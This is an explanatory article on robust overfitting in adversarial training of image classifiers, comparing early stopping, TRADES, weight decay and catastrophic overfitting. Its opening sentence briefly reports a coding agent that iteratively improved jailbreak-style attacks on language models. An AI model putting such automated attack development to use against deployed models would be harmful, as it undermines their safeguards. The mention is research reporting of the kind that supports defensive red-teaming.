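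Agents can also invent attack algorithms for other kinds of model. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly modify existing attacks on language models, and the new versions clearly outperformed all the existing methods in their tests.

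## Why does longer adversarial training make a model less robust?

In their main example of robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% just after the first drop and then declined to 48.6%. The decline did not show up in the loss on adversarial versions of the training images, which kept falling, or in clean accuracy, which was 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked and 86.6% at the end.

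The same pattern appeared on three other image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes).

| Data | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
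| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2* | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

*The paper states this budget inconsistently.

The ImageNet results are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training published models that were already robust. The ℓ∞ model's robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of about 9 points across those epochs. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, whereas the CIFAR-10 network lost only robustness.

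Robustness also drops when measured with AutoAttack, so the drop isn't caused by a failure of PGD, which many other defenses have defeated. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 47.7% at its best checkpoint to 41.8% at the end of training. An overfitted network also remains very robust on the images it trained on. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele measured 89.3% robust accuracy on training images and 37.2% on test images for the same network.

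Ordinary training rarely has this problem. A deep network can fit its training images perfectly and still do well on new ones, so people usually train for as long as they can, and the best checkpoint tends to come near the end. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) found that very long ordinary training doesn't really make ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, robust, although they appear robust under PGD. Some small networks for handwritten digits did keep a little robustness under stronger attacks.

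Since the CIFAR-10 decline begins soon after the learning rate drops, Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lower it more gradually. The curves became smoother, but robust accuracy still declined, and it peaked lower with every gradual schedule than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, the decline began before the rate was lowered. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also found a later decline with Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights. Networks trained with Muon became robust in fewer epochs but still overfit later, and the paper recommends early stopping.

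### Early stopping

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on images the network hasn't trained on:

1. Set aside some of the training images as a validation set.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with PGD and record the robust accuracy.
3. Save the weights whenever this figure reaches a new high.
4. When training ends, take the saved copy and measure it on the test set.

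Many papers skipped the first step and chose the checkpoint on the test set. This leaks information, because the same images are used to select the model and to evaluate it. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 55%. With 10,000 test images, chance typically moves each measured figure by about half a point. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten would average nearly 55.8%, and the excess would be due to chance. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller.

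Rice and colleagues measured how much robust accuracy is lost by choosing a checkpoint without using the test set. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one in their main example. The checkpoint that did best on the held-out images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the whole run. A thousand images are enough because the decline in robust accuracy with longer training is much larger than the noise.

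### Other remedies for overfitting

They also tried the usual ways of preventing overfitting, each at the best strength they could find. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sizes of the weights to the loss, and an ℓ2 penalty adds their squares. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last method uses an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled photographs, then adds them to the training data.

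| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1%* | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 6.9 |

*The checkpoint chosen on the held-out images.

(The paper's main table misprints the ℓ2 drop as 55.2. Its appendix gives the final accuracy as 48.6%, but also lists a drop of 8.8, which fits only 44.8%.)

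The table has no untreated run for comparison. A ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained without any remedy fell from 52.6% to 44.9%, so cutout and mixup probably prevented most of the decline and the ℓ2 penalty almost none. No remedy did better than early stopping. When Rice and colleagues weakened a penalty, the network still overfitted, and when they made it much stronger, the network did equally badly on training and test images.

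Of the remedies, only extra images raised peak robust accuracy by much. Robust accuracy in that row swung by almost ten points between epochs even after training had settled, so the drop of 6.9 points isn't a steady decline. The peak is partly luck because it was picked on the test set from such a noisy curve, but luck is unlikely to account for a six-point lead over the other methods.

### Memorizing the hard images

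Once a network has learned the easy training images, it can lower the loss further only by fitting the hard ones. Dong and colleagues think the labels then become a problem. A standard "one-hot" label gives the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%. If a photograph of a cat looks a little like a dog, a sensible prediction after the worst permitted change might be 60% cat, but the label is still 100% cat. The network can reach 100% by memorizing that photograph, which doesn't help it classify other cats.

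Networks have enough capacity to memorize their training data. When Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on random labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable. A network can therefore reach a low training loss without learning anything that generalizes.

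Two observations fit their explanation. Robust accuracy didn't decline when the perturbation budget was small, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. The same images were also hard for two networks trained from different random starts. The networks' rankings of images by difficulty had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means the rankings put a random pair of images in the same order about 92% of the time.

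The better evidence comes from changing the training. Dong and colleagues kept a running average p of the network's predictions for each image x, and penalized the network for moving far from it on the adversarial version x′:

p ← 0.9 · p + 0.1 · f(x),

loss = usual adversarial loss + w · ‖f(x′) − p̂‖²,

where f gives the predicted probabilities, p̂ is p rescaled to add up to 1, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the network has averaged 60% cat for an image, it now pays a price for claiming 100%. They compared this method, temporal ensembling, with four others, including label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, and co-teaching, which leaves out images whose labels look unreliable.

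| Training | Best under PGD | End under PGD | Drop | End under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.6% | 44.9% | 7.7 | 41.8% |
| With label smoothing | 53.7% | 48.9% | 4.8 | 44.4% |
| With co-teaching | 51.3% | 50.5% | 0.8 | 48.5% |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.8% | 54.8% | 1.0 | 49.6% |

Softening all labels equally removed only about two-fifths of the drop in robustness. Leaving out the suspect images removed nearly all of it but also lowered peak robustness, because the network had fewer images to learn from. This suggests that the hard images cause most of the drop. Temporal ensembling also beat early stopping, with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, compared with 47.7% for plain training.

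An image that is too hard for one network may be manageable for another. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 models of each of four architectures, using six training methods and ten random seeds. When each model was examined at its peak, all 60 ResNet-18 models failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the largest network.

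Lee and Chung also trained networks on the predictions of a robust "teacher" network instead of one-hot labels. The new network overfitted less when the teacher was the best checkpoint of an earlier run of the same architecture, and more when it was the last checkpoint of that run. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that a student network must memorize noise if its teacher is confident about images the student can't learn properly, but not if the teacher is uncertain about them. The proof assumes that the student has this limitation, so it shows how the mechanism would work, but evidence that it occurs in real networks has to come from the experiments.

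Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, suggest why memorization hurts robustness much more than clean accuracy. In their model, one patch of each image holds a signal that reveals the class, and the other patches hold random noise that differs from image to image. The attacker can weaken the signal to almost nothing. The network first learns part of the signal, but so little of it remains under attack that the network makes further progress on the training images by memorizing their noise. That noise doesn't help it classify a new image, so it succeeds when the signal is at full strength but fails when an attacker weakens it. In a small simulation, the network reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training examples, but 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy on new ones.

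This proof covers only the end of training, so it explains a gap between training and test images but not why robust accuracy was higher earlier. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) comes closer to explaining the trade-off seen in the learning curve. It proves, in another simple model, that training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

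Memorization isn't always harmful, even in adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a small two-layer network can fit its training images completely and remain robust on new ones if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation budget. This is consistent with the finding that longer training doesn't reduce robustness at small budgets.

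If the label explanation is right, the drop should be larger at larger budgets, because one-hot labels should become less suitable as the budget grows. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that the drop got smaller instead: 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. But the peak was also lower at larger budgets, and as a share of the peak, the three drops are 11%, 12% and 10%, which shows no clear trend. The result counts against a simple rule that bigger budgets mean more overfitting, but it provides little evidence about whether memorization causes overfitting.

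### Why a wider network helps and longer training doesn't

Widening a network and training it for longer both let it fit the training images more closely, so one might expect them to have similar effects. In ordinary training, test accuracy often rises as networks get bigger, dips around the size at which they can just fit the training set, and then rises again. Researchers call this double descent because test error falls twice. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy follows the same pattern as adversarially trained networks get wider.

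However, longer training reduced robust accuracy at every width tested. Doubling the width of the main network raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, but the wider network still lost seven percentage points between its best result and its final one.

Lee and Chung's counts suggest that training for more epochs gives a network more time to memorize the images it couldn't learn, without adding capacity. A larger network can represent useful patterns that a smaller one can't, so it learns more of the hard images properly.

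The same counts also weaken their claim that these images are the main cause of robust overfitting. The architecture in Rice and colleagues' main example has 1,697 unlearnable images, about a third as many as ResNet-18, yet it lost 8.2 points, slightly more than the 7.7 that Dong and colleagues measured on ResNet-18. A wide network may memorize its few hard images more thoroughly, but in that case the number of hard images alone doesn't determine how much robustness the network loses.

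### Sharp minima and forgotten features

Stutz and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. The robust loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill to a minimum. The landscape for test images is slightly different, so the minimum found in training may lie partway up a slope there. This raises the loss much more in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

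To measure how sharp a minimum is, they moved the weights w by random amounts ν, up to half the length of each layer's weights, and recomputed the adversarial examples:

sharpness = average over ν of [robust loss at w + ν] − [robust loss at w].

Sharpness rose with the test loss as models began to overfit, and training that stopped early ended at flatter points. Across all the models, sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss when measured with random weight changes, and 0.54 when measured with the most damaging ones.

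That is a strong association, but individual models don't follow it closely. Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat regions, produced the flattest model in the main comparison, with a sharpness of 0.28 and a robust accuracy of 41.4%. Training with extra unlabelled images produced a slightly sharper model (0.32) that was more robust (51.1%). Replacing the activation function with Mish made the minimum sharper than in plain training (1.56 against 1.21), but robust accuracy was three points higher. Sharpness may well contribute to overfitting, though it could equally be a side effect of memorization.

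Wei and colleagues argue that a network learns features shared between classes early in training and later drops them to reduce the training loss further. For example, wheels, which both cars and trucks have, help a network tell a car from a frog. But they also raise its score for "truck", which increases the loss when the label is one-hot for "car". To test this explanation, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the score for each class, and added up the similarities between classes. On CIFAR-10, this measure of sharing was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. It barely fell with labels from a teacher network, which can give "truck" some probability for a picture of a car.

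Feature sharing alone can't explain these numbers, because the final network shared far fewer features than the one at epoch 10 but had higher robust accuracy, 42.5% against 36.9%. Nobody has yet forced a network to keep its shared features while leaving everything else unchanged, which would be a more direct test. Memorization is the best supported of these explanations, because changing the labels or removing the suspect images changes how far robust accuracy falls.

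### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

PGD training is slow, so some researchers train against the single-step fast gradient sign method instead. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, used it to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. But some runs showed what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to zero while the network stayed robust to the single-step attack.

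Small choices decided whether robustness collapsed. With a random starting point and a step of 10/255, the network kept 46.06% accuracy under PGD. With a step of 16/255, or with a step of 8/255 from the unaltered image, it kept 0.00%. Both failing settings push colour values to the edge of the budget, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. When the two failing runs were stopped before the collapse, the network kept 40.38% and 38.86% accuracy under PGD, respectively.

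In the collapse, the network has learned to defeat the attack used in training, which is a form of gradient masking. A tester can detect this by running a stronger attack on the training images. The same test does not reveal robust overfitting, because the network really does resist strong attacks on images it has memorized. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues used a step small enough to prevent the collapse, robust test accuracy under single-step training still declined gradually from 46.3% to 40.2%.

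*SORA* (2026) describes several kinds of remedy, including random noise, extra penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains why a collapsed network doesn't recover. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Three-step PGD failed to detect the collapse, as accuracy under it rose to 86%.

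A running average of the weights, which many training programs already keep, stayed at 44–46% throughout. Pan then tested points on a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost about three-quarters of its robustness. Training follows the slope of the loss, and there was almost no slope here to move the weights back toward the average.

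To prevent collapse, Pan checks robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy drops sharply. When this was combined with a new single-step training method, no run collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 50.45%. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Resetting doesn't prevent collapse with the plain single-step method, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

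## Did later training methods beat adversarial training once it was tuned?

Robust overfitting led Rice and colleagues to claim that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched "virtually all" the recent gains from newer algorithms. Their main evidence concerned TRADES, which then held the best published results on several benchmarks.

### What TRADES adds to the loss

An attack can succeed for two reasons, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) explain in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The model may get the image wrong even without an attack, or the image may lie so close to the boundary with another class that a permitted change flips a correct answer. It follows that

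robust accuracy = clean accuracy − share of images that the model gets right but an attacker can flip.

Their main CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%, so the attack flipped 28.3% of the images. Plain adversarial training uses a single loss on the altered images, which mixes the two problems together. TRADES gives each its own term:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over permitted x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

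L is the usual loss on the unaltered image x with label y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalizes the network only for changing its prediction, and doesn't use the label.

Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a cat and an adversarially altered version of it, with "cat" and "dog" as the only classes. The first network gives "cat" a probability of 99% on the original and 60% on the altered version. The second gives it 70% and 60%. Plain adversarial training assigns both networks a loss of 0.51 because it uses only the prediction on the altered version. TRADES with β = 6 assigns them losses of 2.76 and 0.49, so it strongly favours the second network, whose prediction changed less.

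The weight β controls the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

It was reasonable to read TRADES's 56.6% accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack as an algorithmic advance. Zhang and colleagues had derived the loss from a theoretical bound. They used the same kind of network as Mądry and colleagues, a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and a width factor of 10 (WRN-34-10). The older model scored 47.0% under the same attack. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figure by just 0.2 points. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

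But the 47.0% came from the model Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The two teams' models differed in other settings as well as in their loss.

### The matched comparison

Rice and colleagues tested their adversarially trained network with the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used. Its best checkpoint scored 57.7%, about one point more than TRADES. Under a slightly stronger version of PGD, it scored 56.8% and TRADES scored 55.0%.

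They also ran the published TRADES code for longer, with the learning-rate schedule that Mądry and colleagues had used. Robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% (55.0% in the paper's full results table) and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. Plain adversarial training ended at 48.6%. Switching methods therefore changed the score by only one or two points, compared with about six to eight points for switching checkpoints within either method.

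According to the paper, both networks had the same 28-layer architecture, but Zhang and colleagues report using 34 layers. If the plain network was shallower, its result is a little more impressive. A more serious mismatch is that each method was trained with its own team's code and settings.

### AutoAttack finds a near tie

Croce and Hein, who invented neither method, checked both models with AutoAttack. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the networks used for the two newer entries.

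| Model | Network | Budget | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped adversarial training | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 58% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 47.0% | 44.0% |

All three figures fell, but both newer models still led the 2017 model by about nine points. Only three of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 ranked above early-stopped adversarial training, and all three used extra images or pre-training on another dataset.

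Plain adversarial training's lead of 0.3 points over TRADES means little, because its network was twice as wide. When Pang and colleagues trained both sizes by plain adversarial training, the wider one scored 1.1 points higher. The budgets slightly favored TRADES, which was tested at 0.031 rather than 8/255 (about 0.0314). In Pang and colleagues' TRADES runs, that difference was worth about 0.3 points. Correcting for both width and budget would put TRADES ahead by roughly half a point, which is still close to a tie.

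### Early stopping explains only about half the gap

Pang and colleagues found this result odd because the published TRADES code already stopped early, at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate dropped. The 2017 model had trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, which helps explain why TRADES had looked so much better than plain adversarial training. But if both methods stop early, TRADES's new loss should still add something, and it seemed to add nothing. Rice and colleagues' plain network had also beaten the 2017 one without early stopping, with 48.6% at the end of training under ten-step PGD, against 47.0% under twenty-step PGD, so something other than early stopping had to differ.

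They compared the code and found three differences that few papers discussed.

**Weight decay** pulls every weight towards zero at each update:

w ← w − η · (∇L + d · w),

where η is the learning rate and d the strength of the pull. The TRADES code used d = 0.0002, as Mądry and colleagues had. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.

**Batch normalization** rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch of images and updates a running average for use in testing. In evaluation mode, it uses the running average without changing it. The TRADES code generated its training attacks in evaluation mode, while Rice and colleagues used training mode, where every intermediate step of PGD feeds into the running average. The average therefore includes many half-finished adversarial examples.

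The attack's starting point also differed. Rice and colleagues started PGD from a random point anywhere within the budget, while TRADES starts from the original image plus a tiny amount of noise. Without the noise, the gradient would be zero, because the KL term is at its minimum of zero at the original image.

Pang and colleagues estimate that such differences can change robust accuracy by about five points. Their experiments show that most of this change comes from weight decay. The table gives results for a WRN-34-10 trained with plain adversarial training, with one setting changed at a time.

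| Change | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.0005, training mode) | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 85.9% | 46.4% |
| Batch normalization in evaluation mode | 87.4% | 51.9% |
| Adam, a different rule for updating weights | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| Ending the training attack early* | 88.3% | 49.4% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 86.4% | 52.0% |
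| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.1% | 53.0% |
| A smooth activation function | 86.6% | 52.7% |
| A network twice as wide | 87.0% | 53.3% |

*The least robust of three versions.

Accuracy under ten-step PGD differed by 7.2 points between the largest and smallest weight decay. Clean accuracy barely changed, so tuning on unaltered images would have given a researcher no reason to prefer 0.0005. Rice and colleagues had tried several values, each ten times the one before, but had skipped both 0.0001 and 0.0002.

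A smaller weight decay makes the network learn faster and overfit sooner, so the gap in robustness might have come from lowering the learning rate too late. Pang and colleagues checked this by lowering the learning rate at epoch 40, before overfitting began. The networks with less weight decay reached the same clean accuracy as the others but were still less robust.

Batch normalization mattered much less for robustness. Across six architectures, using it in evaluation mode changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.3 and +0.2 points, but raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the starting point.

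Friendly adversarial training stops the training attack before PGD has taken all its steps. It raised clean accuracy by more than two points. Robust accuracy fell by two to three points under AutoAttack, but by only about one point or less under ten-step PGD, which makes the tradeoff look better.

Batch size can similarly distort results. Training with 512 images per batch instead of 128 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Pang and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 55.5%, by raising the learning rate in proportion. Someone who changed the batch size to suit their hardware but not the learning rate could have lost about six points without changing the method.

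These results give a rough breakdown of the nine-point gap between the 2017 model and the early-stopped one. The 2017 model scores 44.0% under AutoAttack, and a WRN-34-10 with the old weight decay reaches 48.7% at its best checkpoint. Raising the weight decay increases this to 52.2%, and widening the network increases it to 53.3%, almost exactly what Croce and Hein measured for Rice and colleagues' model. Early stopping therefore accounts for about half of the gap, though this share is uncertain because the training schedule also changed and the size of each effect may depend on the order in which the changes are added.

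### TRADES and plain training under the same settings

Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES with several combinations of these settings. Their two sets of results allow a fairer comparison than either original paper did. All figures are for a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Weight decay | Batch-norm mode | Plain: clean / AutoAttack | TRADES: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | Training | 82.5% / 48.5% | 80.2% / 49.0% |
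| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | Training | 86.1% / 48.7% | 84.5% / 50.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Training | 86.1% / 52.2% | 84.0% / 53.8% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | Evaluation | 87.4% / 51.9% | 85.5% / 53.8% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | Training | 86.7% / 49.0% | 84.5% / 51.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Training | 87.0% / 53.3% | 85.9% / 54.2% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | Evaluation | 87.6% / 53.1% | 86.4% / 54.4% |

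TRADES has higher robust accuracy in every row, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, but lower clean accuracy, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. The robustness gain is unlikely to be luck, since the standard deviation of the TRADES result on the WRN-34-10 was only 0.1 points over five runs. But TRADES loses about as much clean accuracy as it gains in robust accuracy, so whether it is the better method depends on what the user needs.

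The ranking reverses if each method keeps its own team's weight decay. On the WRN-34-10, plain adversarial training with 0.0005 reaches 52.2%, and TRADES with 0.0002 reaches 51.5% in evaluation mode. Rice and colleagues made roughly the same comparison and also found a small lead for plain training. They had matched the attack and, roughly, the network, but their plain baseline had the better weight decay.

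Testing with PGD also made plain adversarial training look slightly better relative to TRADES. In all six comparisons that used the higher weight decay, including one with a ResNet-18 trained in evaluation mode, TRADES had a larger lead under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. On the WRN-34-20 in training mode, plain adversarial training led by 0.2 points under PGD, but TRADES led by 1.0 under AutoAttack.

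Most of Zhang and colleagues' original lead over the 2017 model came from things other than their loss, TRADES. At the weight decay both teams used, early stopping and the newer schedule bring plain adversarial training to 48.7%, and TRADES adds about two points. Some variation is still unexplained. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original settings, they got 51.9% at a budget of 0.031, but the model Zhang and colleagues released scores 53.1%.

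Raising the weight decay was enough to put TRADES first among the methods without extra data that Pang and colleagues list from the AutoAttack leaderboard at 8/255. It reached 53.9% on average with a WRN-34-10 and 54.4% with a WRN-34-20, while the best four other methods scored between 52.8% and 53.7%. That 0.9-point range is about a quarter of the difference that weight decay alone can make.

The new order isn't a fair ranking either, because nobody retrained the other methods for that table. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 training methods. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. Some methods probably ranked higher or lower because of their settings. The higher weight decay also helped two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, but by only 1.1 and 1.4 points,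 so the benefit varies by method.

### What "virtually all" covered

Rice and colleagues name four recent methods to support their claim. They reran only TRADES, and they compared against it using PGD on CIFAR-10.

The evidence for the other three is indirect. ME-Net reported 52.8% on CIFAR-10, which early-stopped training beats, and later fell to 26.3% under AutoAttack. For logit pairing, which encourages similar logits for different images, Rice and colleagues cite *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-based Attacks*, whose title casts doubt on the gain. Feature denoising, which builds noise-removing steps into the network, had its best-known results on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues tested no competing method.

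Rice and colleagues' results under an ℓ2 limit show why a rerun needs care. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 128/255, TRADES reached 46.4% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, 25 points below the 71.6% for plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had published no ℓ2 settings for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues used attack settings that had worked for plain adversarial training. The gap is therefore not good evidence that TRADES is the weaker method, and Rice and colleagues don't present it that way.

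In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, early-stopped adversarial training did at least as well as every published method that used no extra data, including many that Rice and colleagues never ran. The closest method had 52.8% robust accuracy, near enough that a different network or weight decay could reverse the ranking. This is good evidence that the newer methods had brought little measurable progress beyond a well-run baseline, though some of their ideas might still help if added to that baseline.

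The claim has much less support on CIFAR-100. Rice and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 28.1% on that dataset, but AutoAttack reduced it to 19.0%. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the reported accuracy from 58% to 53.4%.

Robust overfitting, rather than a stronger attack, may have caused most of the larger drop. The CIFAR-100 model that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 53.8%. Auto-PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is close to the attack that Rice and colleagues used, reduced its accuracy to 20.6%. In Rice and colleagues' run, clean accuracy was 52.7% at the best checkpoint and 54.1% at the end, when robust accuracy had already fallen to 21.4%. Croce and Hein's figures therefore fit a checkpoint from near the end of training much better than the early-stopped one. If they tested a late checkpoint, the early-stopped network's accuracy under AutoAttack remains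 unknown. Either way, the only other CIFAR-100 model in their study used pre-training, so the results couldn't show whether early stopping matches newer methods on CIFAR-100.

### Controlled comparisons since 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the most extensive recent comparison of TRADES and plain adversarial training. It compares the two methods across 40 pre-trained networks, three ways of adapting a network to a new task and six small datasets, with settings tuned separately for each of the 1,440 combinations. TRADES did better overall, especially in large networks. The two methods did about equally well with attention-based networks, such as vision transformers.

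One small network ranks near the top with both losses, averaging 48.9% accuracy with TRADES and 42.9% with plain adversarial training. These averages cover unaltered images, three kinds of attack, and ordinary problems such as blur and snow, so they don't measure robust accuracy alone. The study also used the ordinary loss to generate training attacks for both methods, instead of TRADES's KL term. Its fixed computing budget for tuning gave slower networks fewer trials. With those limits, its results agree with earlier ones that TRADES keeps an advantage after tuning, though the size of that advantage depends on the network.

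Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, instead held the settings fixed and compared more than twenty methods, most of them single-step. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method for 100 epochs, using no extra data and a weight decay of 0.0005, and chose each checkpoint on 1,000 held-out images. They conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or beat PGD adversarial training with much less computation.

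Whether the best of them beat it depends on which version of the baseline one uses:

| Method | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| The same with weight averaging | 55.1% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT, a single-step method | 55.3% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| LIET, a single-step method | 56.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |

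Under AutoAttack, NuAT scores almost six points higher than the first row but 0.4 points lower than the second. Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights, to every method, so the second row is the fair comparison. The first row is also low compared with earlier work, since Pang and colleagues had reached 48.5% in 2020 with plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and no averaging. Both single-step methods beat even the stronger baseline under ten-step PGD but fall below it under AutoAttack. They were still faster, reaching nearly the same robustness in around two-fifths of the time.

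Using the same settings for every method doesn't tune them all equally, because a method may need different ones. Two methods in the benchmark had very uneven results across three runs. One of them, ELLE, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. Another setting might have prevented this, but searching for better settings doesn't always help. *SORA* reports a wider search for AAER, another single-step method, which still produced no robust network. In many of those runs, the network gave every image the most common label in the training data. A variant of AAER had kept 47.4% accuracy in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 test, so a good result on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data.

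New training methods often report gains smaller than the effect of these settings. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares its method with plain adversarial training, TRADES and two later methods on three datasets. Under AutoAttack, its method beats the best of the others by 0.4, 2.0 and 2.2 points. The paper reports the best and final checkpoints for each method, so readers can see how much of the difference between methods comes from overfitting.

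Training settings have become more uniform. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses a weight decay of 0.0005 throughout. It follows Pang and colleagues' settings in one set of experiments and switches to 200 epochs in another to match the methods used for comparison. For TRADES, it keeps β at 6, the value Zhang and colleagues chose in 2019 for a network trained with a weight decay of 0.0002.

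## Which gains over adversarial training have held up?

The training losses introduced in 2019 and 2020 improved robust accuracy by at most a point or two over tuned adversarial training. But the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is now 73.71%, twenty points above the early-stopped network that Rice and colleagues published in 2020. The table shows this progress in RobustBench scores, using the lowest known robust accuracy for each network.

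| Date | Main change | Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Early stopping, more weight decay | WRN-34-20 | None | 53.42% |
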